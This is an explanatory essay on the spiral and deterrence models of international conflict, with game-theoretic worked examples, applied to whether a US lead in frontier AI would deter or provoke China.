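# Does a state's lead in AI deter its rivals or provoke them? The spiral model and the deterrence model

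## What do the spiral model and the deterrence model say?

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts of how conflict between states begins and grows. They differ over how a rival responds to a stronger opponent. In the spiral model, strength frightens a rival that wanted only to be safe. The rival arms in response, and each side's precautions make the other more hostile. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand. War comes when it thinks its opponent is weak, and visible strength holds it back. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), when the debate was about how to deal with the Soviet Union.

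The same disagreement applies to artificial intelligence. If the United States builds AI systems far better than China's, Chinese leaders might decide that a challenge is hopeless, or that they must make almost any sacrifice to catch up. The technology alone doesn't determine which they choose, because in both models the outcome depends on what the rival wants and what it believes about the leading state.

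### The security dilemma

No authority makes and enforces laws over states, so each state has to protect itself, and the usual ways of doing so threaten others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with private life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before 1914, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks this view was half right, but it overlooked that German trade and colonies were at the mercy of the British fleet in any quarrel, whatever London intended.

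The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A state that arms for defence gets "too much and too little", in Jervis's phrase (quoted in the NonZero Newsletter). It gets too much because it can now attack as well as defend, and too little because its neighbours arm in turn and cancel part of the gain.

A security seeker is a state that wants to keep what it has and would not expand if it felt safe. An expansionist state wants more than security. (When political scientists write that a state "wants" or "fears" something, they mean the people who make its policy.) In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Charles Glaser (1992) prefers "not-greedy" and "greedy", because the more common label for a security seeker, "status quo power", suggests a state that will leave others alone. A state that does not want anyone else's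 territory may still start a war because it thinks its safety requires one, and its neighbours may need to deter it.

### The spiral model

In the spiral model, the rival wants only security but does not know whether the same is true of the stronger state. Even if it believes the stronger state's intentions are good now, it cannot be sure they will stay that way because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors. So it treats the other state's strength as a danger.

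Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, describes the spiral model in a teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. One government threatens or punishes another, believing that this will improve the other's behaviour. The target, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first government concludes that it had been too mild and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The standard example is Europe before 1914, where, on this reading, the great powers armed against dangers that their own arming had helped to create.

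Jervis adds a psychological account of why leaders do not notice what they are doing. They know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that the rival knows it too. They therefore conclude that the rival has no honest reason to object to their arms, and that if it does object, it must be planning aggression. Jervis found a nearly pure example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty. Senator Tom Connally asked whether any nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning an attack. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said no, and cited the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, but Jervis argues that this comparison with private life does not hold between states.

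The next year the same assumption helped to widen the Korean War. As American troops moved towards the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were sure they had given no cause for alarm, so they could explain it only by China's unremitting hostility. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes this case and notes that Americans are not alone in the habit. India saw the Chinese point of view clearly in 1950, but regarded China's attack on India in 1962 as wholly unprovoked. Jervis concludes that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it.

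Most of these cases involve government actions. Jervis's chapter also covers advantages that a state simply has, and a lead in AI is primarily one of these. He wrote that American statesmen after 1945 could not see that their country's huge power "represents a standing threat to much of the rest of the world", even when they used it for others' good. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a student's digest of the book, includes the passage. If Jervis is right, a leading state can set off the process without threatening anyone, and it will be slow to understand the reaction.

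The spiral model implies a policy of conciliation, because firmness confirms the rival's fears and concessions relieve them. The model also undercuts a common argument for arming when in doubt, which Jervis takes from Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan. Perle held that the United States would need the weapons if the Soviet Union was aggressive, and would merely have wasted some money if it was not. But under the spiral model, the weapons may also produce the hostility they were meant to insure against.

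Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, criticizes Jervis for combining several processes, only some of which involve a mistake. Sometimes a government knows that its measures will threaten others and provoke a response, but takes them because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this tragedy, and it involves no misperception. In other cases a government expects threats to produce compliance when they usually produce resistance, or, like Acheson at the Yalu, harms an interest that it did not know the other side had. Those are blunders, and better information could in principle prevent them. Van Evera would reserve the name "spiral model" for the blunders. The wider sense, which includes the tragic cases, suits a lead in AI better, since such a lead could frighten Chinese leaders who had read American intentions correctly but did not trust them to last. The distinction still matters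 for remedies, because explaining one's intentions better does not help when both sides already understand each other.

### The deterrence model

In the deterrence model, the rival is expansionist and unafraid. It understands that the other state wants only to keep what it has, so it sees no danger in that state's weapons unless the rival itself attacks. But it doubts whether the other state has the strength and the will to resist.

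According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, conflict in the deterrence model comes from two mistakes. First, the defender makes concessions in the hope of satisfying the rival, who concludes that its threats worked and that more threats will win more concessions. Then, when the defender finally announces that it will fight, the rival doesn't believe it, pushes further, and starts a war it would have avoided had it known the defender was serious. The standard example is the 1930s, when Britain believed Hitler's grievances were limited and partly legitimate, made concessions to him, and then could not convince him that the concessions had ended.

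In the deterrence model, firmness restrains a rival and concessions embolden it, so a state should openly refuse its demands, even on small matters. Retreating over something trivial lowers the rival's estimate of what the state would do over something vital. In the spiral model this connection is weak, and a government can give way on one question without inviting demands on the next.

Glaser warns against a confusion that the name invites, and which Jervis's own wording encouraged, since in 1976 he called the model simply "deterrence theory". Deterrence theory is the general study of how threats prevent action. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, gives its core in a sentence: one actor deters another by convincing him that the punishment he can expect for an act outweighs its value to him. The expected punishment has two parts, the cost of the punishment and the probability that it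 will come. If V is the value of the act to the rival, C the cost of the punishment and p its probability, all as the rival sees them, then deterrence holds as long as

V < p × C

Nothing in that expression depends on why the rival wants V. It might be greed, or it might be fear. The deterrence model adds a good deal to it. Glaser lists five points on which deterrence theory in general is nearly silent and the deterrence model takes a definite position:

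- the rival is highly expansionist;
- the two states have few interests in common;
- the rival knows that the defender has no aggressive aims;
- the rival reads concessions as weakness;
- credibility on one issue is tightly bound to credibility on others.

A reader can accept the inequality and reject all five. If an American lead in AI kept China from attacking somebody, deterrence would have succeeded. But that would not show that the deterrence model describes China correctly, because a frightened security seeker can also decide that an attack would do it more harm than good. If China remained afraid, the same lead could also be driving it to arm.

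### A disagreement about the rival

Jervis did not see the two models as rival theories of world politics. In the 1960s, the psychologists and peace researchers who wrote about spirals urged conciliation of the Soviet Union, while advocates of deterrence urged firmness. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that they disagreed because they perceived Soviet intentions differently, not because of their morals or general views of international relations. Spiral theorists took the Soviet Union to be a basically satisfied power acting out of fear, but he complained that they gave little or no evidence for this. Twenty years later, Jervis still held that the dispute was about the intentions of particular states.

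I think this is correct but incomplete, and it makes the question about AI harder than it looks, because the evidence of a state's intentions is ambiguous.

Two states can arm, threaten each other and grow more suspicious, as they would in a spiral, without fitting the spiral model. Jervis's example is the United States and Japan in the 1930s. Their hostility grew year by year until the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later, but Jervis argues that the escalation revealed incompatible goals rather than creating them. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its domination of China, and the United States would fight rather than allow that domination. Conversely, Glaser argues that proof that Germany wanted war in 1914 would not refute the spiral model unless it also showed that insecurity was not the reason Germany wanted it.

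The textbook cases don't fit the models neatly either. Jervis doubts that Britain and Hitler could have avoided the Second World War by understanding each other better, since both preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. He says the powers in 1914 may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately. He keeps the models because they summarise two important sets of dynamics, a modest claim that the objections don't refute.

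A rival may also fit neither description. Glaser's main complaint about the pair is that they leave out the state that is greedy and insecure at once. Firmness may frighten such a state and concessions may tempt it. Van Evera's handout makes room for this by asking how a rival responds to threats and to concessions separately, which gives four cases:

- both threats and concessions improve its behaviour;
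- both make it worse;
- concessions improve it and threats make it worse, as in the spiral model;
- threats improve it and concessions make it worse, as in the deterrence model.

Van Evera thinks that one policy often works where the other does harm, and the choice matters most in those cases. The other two cases are still useful for avoiding bad inferences. For instance, if restrictions on chip sales made China more hostile, lifting them would not necessarily make China less hostile.

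The handout also gives conditions for telling which model applies. The most important are whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. An aggressor that knows it is one will assume that others know too, and will take any concession as a sign of weakness. But some aggressors, such as Van Evera's example of Germany under Wilhelm II, forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it. They see firmness as unjust, so conciliation may be safer even with them. It also matters whether the rival's claims are legitimate and whether the rival believes they are. Conceding an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than conceding a legitimate one, but refusing is more dangerous when the rival sincerely believes it is in the right.

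Concessions are also riskier when the recipient is strong, because a strong state is more likely to attribute them to its own threats. The same is true when the thing conceded is cumulative, meaning that it helps the recipient take more. China is strong, and advanced chips are plausibly cumulative, since a state can use them to build better AI. Both conditions count against concessions on chips, but neither shows that China is an aggressor, which is the condition that most of the rest depends on.

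### What an AI lead is, and what it might restrain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A state's AI lead is the margin by which its frontier AI, and the chips and computing power behind it, exceed a rival's. A lead is commanding when the rival cannot expect to close it soon. Both the spiral model and the deterrence model depend on perceptions, so what matters is the lead the rival's leaders believe exists, which may be larger or smaller than the real one.

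A government with a lead in this sense can threaten nobody, use the lead to press demands, or share some of the benefits, so the lead itself is neither a threat nor a concession. Van Evera's conditions apply most directly to those choices, while Jervis's remark about standing threats applies most directly to the lead itself. A rival can respond by counter-arming, which means anything it does to cancel the lead, whether building its own chips and models, copying or stealing the leader's, or strengthening other weapons.

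People who say that a lead would restrain China may mean that China would refrain from military aggression, that it would stop trying to catch up, or that it would accept terms set by the United States. These claims differ in what punishment is supposed to restrain China.

Superior AI fairly clearly helps deter military aggression if it makes the leader stronger militarily, because it then raises C, the cost to the rival of starting a war. It may raise p less, because p depends on whether the rival believes that the leader would fight.

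A lead in AI does not by itself threaten a rival with punishment for catching up. The leader would have to threaten something extra, such as sabotage or an attack, if the rival builds data centres and trains models. The rival might still give up because the effort looked futile, but that would be discouragement rather than fear of punishment. The lead may also make catching up more valuable to a rival that fears it. Jervis observed in 1978 that when one state gains safety by being more powerful than most others, the more vulnerable ones grow apprehensive and acquire more arms. Ten years later he added that leading powers often underestimate how strongly others will resist their growth. A commanding lead could therefore prevent an attack without ending the race, because the rival's fear of the leader could both deter it from attacking and motivate it to keep building.

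Making a rival accept terms is harder still. Political scientists call this compellence, as distinct from deterrence, which aims only to stop a state from acting. Glaser notes that a state with this aim might want to make its rival less secure, so that it can offer to reduce the danger in return for what it demands. The spiral model implies nearly the opposite policy. Jervis warns that coercion requires a rival for whom a breakdown is the worst possible outcome. A rival that can tolerate a breakdown will probably refuse and conclude that the coercer is aggressive. Japan in 1941 is a discouraging precedent. Its leaders thought accepting the American terms would mean giving up national survival, and the demand that they accept ended in the attack that American strength was supposed to prevent.

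## When does strength frighten a rival, and when does it restrain one?

Jervis attributed spirals largely to leaders' mistaken belief that their rival knows they are peaceful. Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to show that governments can enter a spiral without any error of reasoning. They have also used it to identify the fairly specific conditions under which fear or restraint can be a rational response to a stronger opponent.

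Jervis observed that governments often cannot infer motives from weapons and therefore assume the worst. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, replies that this is a logical mistake. If a peaceful state and an aggressive one would buy the same weapons, the purchase doesn't show which kind of state the buyer is, so it should not change a rival's opinion. He also notes that the phrase "too much and too little" explains less than it seems to. When neighbours arm in response, a state loses some of what it gained by arming, but that does not explain why it would end up less safe than before. Glaser's main explanation is that the rival comes to think worse of the state's motives. A rational spiral therefore requires that a build-up be real evidence of bad intentions, even when the state arming wants only security.

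### What a rival can learn from a build-up

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997), shows how this can happen. In the model, each of two states is either a security seeker or greedy. Neither knows which the other is, but each receives a private piece of intelligence about the other that is right more often than wrong. A state becomes fearful if its intelligence points to a greedy opponent and trusting if it points to a security seeker. Since either kind of state can be fearful or trusting, there are four types.

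A state knows its own type but is uncertain about two things, what the other state wants and what the other state believes about it. Arlt (2018), in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, a review of formal models, sets out the order of play:

1. Each state decides whether to attack immediately. Unless striking first brings a very large advantage, neither does.
2. Each decides whether to build weapons, without seeing the other's decision. Weapons cost money and raise the chance of winning a war.
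3. Each sees whether the other has built, and decides again whether to attack.

In the equilibrium that matters here (a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own), trusting security seekers are the only states that don't build. Greedy states build because they intend to fight, and fearful security seekers build because they expect an attack.

Suppose that both states are fearful security seekers. When each sees the other build, it can rule out that its rival is a trusting security seeker, so the rival must be either greedy or fearful. The probability that the rival is greedy therefore rises. Each state becomes more afraid, and because there is an advantage in striking first, both attack. Neither wanted anything that belonged to the other, and both reasoned correctly from what they saw, but their intelligence happened to be misleading.

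The result depends on each state's uncertainty about the other's fears. If each were certain that the other feared it, it would expect even a security seeker to build, and would learn nothing from the other's buildup. Jervis had examined the extreme case in which leaders are sure that the rival feels safe, as Acheson was in 1949. Glaser points out that Kydd's argument requires only that leaders think the rival might feel safe. The process can also run in reverse, because a state that does not build shows that it is a trusting security seeker, the only type that would hold back.

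Kydd did not think tragedies of this kind were common. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 30 percent of states are greedy and that intelligence is right four times in five. In 49 percent of pairs, both states are security seekers. Both receive false alarms in 4 percent of those pairs (0.2 × 0.2), so about 2 percent of all pairs fight a war that neither state wanted. The other 51 percent of pairs include a greedy state, and they fight because it attacks. Fewer than one war in twenty is therefore a tragedy, and better intelligence would reduce that share.

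Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky dispute this in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023). They study states that meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's actions, where neither side knows when the other has misread it. A single misreading can then start a long period of hostility, and tragic conflict can remain fairly common even when misreadings become very rare. The United States and China deal with each other continually, so the repeated model seems closer to their situation. Kydd's model still shows more clearly what a rival can infer from one large step.

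### A worked example

Suppose a leading state is deciding whether to push for a commanding lead in AI while a rival watches. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is expansionist, and it will counter-arm if that estimate rises above 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the Chinese leadership's beliefs in this way.

The threshold of 0.40 need not be arbitrary. In the game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky use for the spiral model, a security seeker gets 1 if both sides hold back and 0 if both arm. It gets g if it arms alone, where g is less than 1, and −l if it holds back while the other arms. An expansionist opponent always arms. If q is the probability that the opponent is expansionist, and a security-seeking opponent would hold back, then holding back is worth (1 − q) − ql and arming is worth (1 − q)g. Holding back is better as long as

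q < (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

With g = 0.4 and l = 0.9, the threshold is 0.40. If falling behind were much worse, say l = 2.4, the threshold would fall to 0.20, and a rival with a suspicion of 0.30 would arm before the leader had done anything.

Suppose now that an expansionist leader would push for a commanding lead with probability 0.9 and a security seeker with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule tells the rival how far to revise its belief when it sees a push. It divides the probability of seeing a push from an expansionist by the total probability of seeing a push from anyone:

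(0.9 × 0.30) / (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

The rival is now above its threshold, so it counter-arms. But suppose the rival thinks that security seekers in the leader's position are frightened and therefore push with probability 0.85. The same push then raises the rival's suspicion only to 0.31, so it does not react.

| What the rival sees | Probability that a security seeker would push | Suspicion afterwards | Does the rival counter-arm? |
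|---|---|---|---|
| A push | 0.50 | 0.44 | Yes |
| A push | 0.85 | 0.31 | No |
| Restraint | 0.50 | 0.08 | No |
| Restraint | 0.85 | 0.22 | No |

The leader acts the same way in the top two rows, which differ only in whether the rival understands that the leader may be acting out of fear. With the other numbers fixed, the rival counter-arms if it thinks a security seeker would push with a probability below about 0.58. An American push should therefore alarm Chinese leaders less if they believe Americans are afraid of losing to China than if they believe Americans feel safe and are pushing anyway.

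The rival's initial suspicion also matters. A rival whose suspicion began at 0.20 would reach only 0.31 after the push in the first row, and any rival that began below 0.27 would stay under its threshold. So a step that would set off a race when relations are bad might not do so when they are good.

This reassuring result is limited because the calculation changes only the rival's opinion of the leader's motives. A commanding lead might also increase l, the harm that the rival would suffer if it had held back and the leader turned out to be hostile. If l rises from 0.9 to 1.4, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.30. A suspicion of 0.31 is then enough to make the rival counter-arm, even though it understands that the leader may only be afraid. How far AI increases l depends partly on whether it makes attack easier than defence.

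### How restraint can reassure

In the third row of the table, the rival's suspicion falls from 0.30 to 0.08 after it sees the leader hold back. Holding back is a costly signal of reassurance, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by it. An expansionist leader would give up the lead only one time in ten, whereas a security seeker would do so half the time, so a security seeker is five times as likely to show restraint.

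A speech about peaceful intentions does not reassure a rival if both kinds of leader would give it. Restraint also reassures less when security seekers are badly frightened. In the last row suspicion falls only to 0.22, because hardly any leader of either kind holds back. If the rival recognises the leader's fear, a push looks less menacing, but the leader also has less chance of proving its good intentions by holding back.

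Kydd adds that a concession must carry a moderate risk to be convincing. An aggressive state will also make a concession that has no military importance, while a security seeker will not make one that is too dangerous. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that any suitable concession falls between these extremes. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the question in a laboratory, using a later model of Kydd's in which players meet twice and the stakes of the first meeting can vary.

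In their version, a benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other. A hostile player has these two the other way round. Either kind gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. Let t be the probability that each player gives to the other's being benign, and α the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's. When t is below one half, working through these payoffs shows that first-round cooperation can identify benign players reliably if

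2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

Below the lower limit, hostile players cooperate in the first round to set up a bigger betrayal in the second. Above the upper limit, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. With t = 0.25, the first round must matter at least half as much as the second, and at most equally. With t = 0.10, α must lie between 0.20 and 0.25. The range never disappears, which supports Kydd's claim that security seekers can always find some way to reassure each other. But for governments that deeply distrust each other the range is very narrow, and in practice they would not know the numbers.

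Yoder and Haynes found that their subjects cooperated best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. However, they cooperated much less often than the model implied, and initial distrust made reassurance significantly harder. The experiment suggests that people update their beliefs less in response to an honest signal than Bayes' rule prescribes. It does not settle how Washington and Beijing would behave, because laboratory subjects are not governments.

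A state that leads in AI probably can't persuade anyone by promising to use the technology responsibly, because such a promise is too easy to make. Most security seekers, however, would not risk handing over their best models. A limit on some military use that the other side could check might fall between the two. In Kydd's 1997 model, the states most likely to hold back as a signal are weak ones and those that would find racing and war expensive. This gives a reason to doubt that a state with a comfortable lead and plenty of money would make such an offer.

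### When strength restrains

The deterrence side starts from a rival whose motive is gain. Suppose an expansionist rival would gain 10 from a successful challenge, such as the seizure of disputed territory, and lose 10 from a failed one. If p is its chance of success, a challenge is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

At p = 0.6 this comes to 2, so the rival goes ahead. If the leader's strength reduces p to 0.3, it comes to −4, and the rival holds back. The dividing line is p = 0.5. Below it, the rival holds back because it expects to lose, even if it is as greedy as before and certain that the leader's intentions are peaceful.

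This calculation assumes that the rival loses nothing by holding back, but a rival that fears the leader may expect to lose something. Suppose it values living under the leader's superiority at −6, perhaps because the leader cannot commit to not using its power later. At p = 0.3 a challenge is still worth −4, but waiting is worth −6, so the rival challenges. The leader's strength has made a challenge less likely to succeed, but it has also made waiting worse. It restrains the rival only if the effect on the odds is larger. An expansionist state can therefore be easier to deter than a frightened one, provided it is content to keep what it has when expansion looks hopeless.

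In *Arms Races and Arms Control*, Kydd (2000) later modeled what he called the hawk perspective, in which two states with opposing interests bargain over how to divide what they dispute. In Arlt's account of the model, one state makes an offer, which the other accepts or rejects. Both then decide how much of their income to spend on arms. One state makes a second offer, and finally each decides whether to attack. More arms improve a state's chance of winning a war, and therefore the bargain it can get, but leave less income for everything else.

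In Kydd's model, states that know each other's resources neither race nor fight, because some division always suits both better than war. An arms race can occur when at least one side may be unable to bear the strain of higher military spending and the other is unsure whether it can. This race doesn't lead to war, and it may even make war less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power. Kydd concludes that two common criticisms of arms control have some force: it is hardest to achieve in the disputes where states most need it, and the races it would prevent are not necessarily dangerous.

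Kydd's two models lead to opposite conclusions about arms races mainly because the states in them are uncertain about different things. In the 1997 model, the states don't know each other's motives, and a state that builds arms looks more likely to have the worse motive. In the 2000 model, they know that their aims conflict but are unsure of each other's resources, so building arms reveals information they need to reach a settlement. The 2000 model also makes peace easier by leaving out any advantage from striking first and assuming that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over. If Americans and Chinese mainly disagree about whether China can afford to keep pace in chips and data centres, an AI race might settle the question and ease tensions. If they mainly wonder what the other would do with superiority, the 1997 model is the better guide.

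A race can also end in stable deterrence. The draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) considers states that know each other's aims and add to their arsenals each year. Two equal states usually build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. They stop at two units each if an attacker needs twice the defender's forces to win, and at three each if it needs one and a half times as many. The closer the required ratio is to one, the longer they build, and at one they never stop.

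Fearon also pairs a security seeker with a greedy state, and here the security seeker arms more on average. It needs weapons to avoid attack or extortion, whereas the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army it will not be able to use. An observer who counted weapons to identify the aggressor would therefore tend to pick the wrong state. The size of a build-up is poor evidence of motive unless the observer also knows how vulnerable the builder feels.

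### How a small doubt can make everyone arm

A suspicion of 0.30 is fairly high. In Kydd's 1997 model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that this result depends on assuming only a few distinct types of state. In their model, governments differ by degrees in how readily they arm, and each knows only its own inclination.

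Suppose that 1 percent of governments would arm whatever the other side did. Another 2 percent would arm if they saw even a 1 percent chance of facing an armed opponent. Everyone can work out that these governments will arm too, so the chance is now 3 percent. Governments that find a 3 percent chance too high then arm as well, and the chance rises again. If each increase leads another group to arm, the process continues until every government has armed. Nearly all of them would have preferred that nobody did, and each thought it extremely unlikely that the other was truly hostile.

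The chain stops if the share of governments that arm reaches a level that alarms none of the rest enough to arm too. Baliga and Sjöström's argument therefore requires considerable uncertainty about how much each government gains or loses by arming. It is plausible that AI meets this condition, since outsiders know little about what either leadership thinks a lead is worth.

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk can prevent an arms race, even though governments can lie without penalty and their messages don't bind them. Talk helps because not every government claims to be peaceful. Very tough governments, which will arm in any case, send a peaceful message so that the other side won't arm. Ordinary governments send the same message for the same reason. Governments in the middle care most about matching the other side, so they send a hostile message, after which both sides are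 certain to arm. Because these governments identify themselves, the rest can be more confident in each other. If very tough governments are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

The danger is that a very tough government can sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet. This was part of his policy of signing treaties he did not intend to respect. By contrast, they suggest that the test ban treaty of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides.

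Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic. In their model, states are unsure whether the technology favours the attacker so much that cooperation would be foolish. Each state receives a slightly inaccurate reading of the attacker's advantage. A state whose reading shows a very large advantage will certainly arm. A state whose reading is slightly lower thinks the other may well have seen the very large advantage, so it arms too. The same reasoning then applies to a state with a slightly lower reading still, and so on. Under their assumptions nobody cooperates, however small an advantage the readings show. Two states can both be certain that cooperation is safe, and each certain that the other is certain, and still arm because they are unsure what the other believes about their own beliefs at some further level. In many such cases talking beforehand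 does not help.

AI seems to involve both kinds of doubt. American and Chinese officials are unsure of each other's intentions, and talks might reduce that doubt. They are also unsure how advanced AI will affect warfare, but neither side has private information about this to share with the other.

### Would trust end the race?

In Kydd's 1997 model and in Baliga and Sjöström's, two security seekers could stop arming if each knew that the other was one too. But in Acharya and Ramsay's model, doubts about the technology can keep even these two arming. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side would hold back if it were sure that the other would. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and turns to the hare only from fear that the other will go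 after a hare.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither competed than if both did. A government that was certain its rival would hold back would take advantage by competing. So one can distinguish the two games by asking what a government would do if it knew the other would hold back.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, apply this distinction to AI. They consider two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. The first to succeed gets a value of A and the other gets B. If they choose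 the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control over the AI, misuse, or war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

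and an assurance game if c is the larger. Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so that the left side is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a smaller and a larger shared danger.

| Shared danger | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | The other accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| c = 25 | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 |

With c = 10, the country should accelerate whether the other does (50 rather than 34) or not (66 rather than 60). Both therefore end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With c = 25, it should accelerate only if it expects the other to. The countries can end up with 60 each if they trust one another, or 35 each if they don't.

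Reassurance can work in the second case but not in the first, where an American government convinced of China's restraint would accelerate and get a payoff of 66. To stop the race in that case, the two countries would have to change the payoffs by sharing more of the benefits (which raises B), coming to see acceleration as more dangerous (which raises c), or punishing whoever breaks an agreement.

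Punishment requires time. Abraham and colleagues also examine a version in which the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Let p be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round, C what a country earns in the meantime when neither accelerates, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If countries fix their pace in advance, neither wants to depart from mutual restraint as long as

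((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c = 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, the payoff per round from restraint must be about 0.7 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be 6 higher. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI looks closer. It is also doubtful that C exceeds F at all, because a company or country that moves faster can usually sell better products in the meantime. Countries that can punish each other have an easier condition to meet. If AGI is probably a long way off, they only need to be better off in the meantime if both hold back than if both accelerate, though each must be able to detect when the other breaks the agreement.

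The RAND game leaves out most of what makes a lead interesting, because its two countries are identical and agree about every payoff and risk. Neither is ahead, and neither can learn anything alarming about the other. The game shows how a race can persist even when neither side is suspicious. Kydd's 1997 model explains how a race can start from suspicion.

Glaser observes that a security seeker facing a greedy opponent may come to want expansion, because extra territory or a weaker enemy would make it safer. Its preferences then change from those of an assurance game to those of a prisoner's dilemma. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should not vary with the type of opponent, and Glaser accepts that a proper treatment would need a game of several periods. But if he is broadly right, two governments could be in a prisoner's dilemma over AI simply because each thinks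 the other is greedy, and reassurance might still get them out of it.

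## What kind of advantage is a lead in AI?

How much a rival fears a lead depends on what it would lose by holding back if the leader turned out to be hostile (the quantity l in the earlier calculations). American officials disagreed about the size of this loss when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters, in a passage Jervis quotes, thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being behind; otherwise it must react to any sign of danger, however ambiguous.

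Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether military technology makes attacking easier than defending and whether it lets states tell each other's offensive forces from defensive ones. For AI, it also matters how well a rival can see a lead and how long the lead lasts.

### Jervis's four worlds

The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis separates two questions here. One is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. If the answer is 50 cents and one side adds $100 million of offensive forces, the other can offset them with $50 million. The first side then needs only $25 million to respond, and the race dies out. If the answer is $1.50, the other side must spend $150 million and the first must respond with $225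 million, so the race accelerates.

The other question is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into war even when both states want only security.

A state can escape the dilemma if it can buy forces that protect it but could not invade anyone. Jervis's clearest examples are fixed in place: fortresses, early-warning systems, and Russia's different railway gauge. Mobile forces are harder to classify. Even anti-aircraft weapons, which look purely defensive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

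Combining the two features gives four worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Security seekers have to behave like aggressors. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A security dilemma exists, but a milder one. Example: most of history, when armies and mobile guns supplemented fortifications |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | There is no security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Example: a hypothetical world in which both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines, and submarines are easy to find | States are safe, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. Example: Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their own weapons |

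Europe before 1914 appears twice in the table because its leaders expected attackers to win quickly and with few losses, when trenches and machine guns actually gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Where AI belongs in the table therefore depends on both what the technology can do and what governments think it can do.

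### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. When each of two states can destroy the other's cities even after suffering an attack, neither has much reason to attack. Jervis therefore counts missiles kept for retaliation as defensive and a shield over a state's own cities as offensive, because a shielded state could attack without fearing retaliation. The ability to find the other side's missile submarines is offensive for the same reason.

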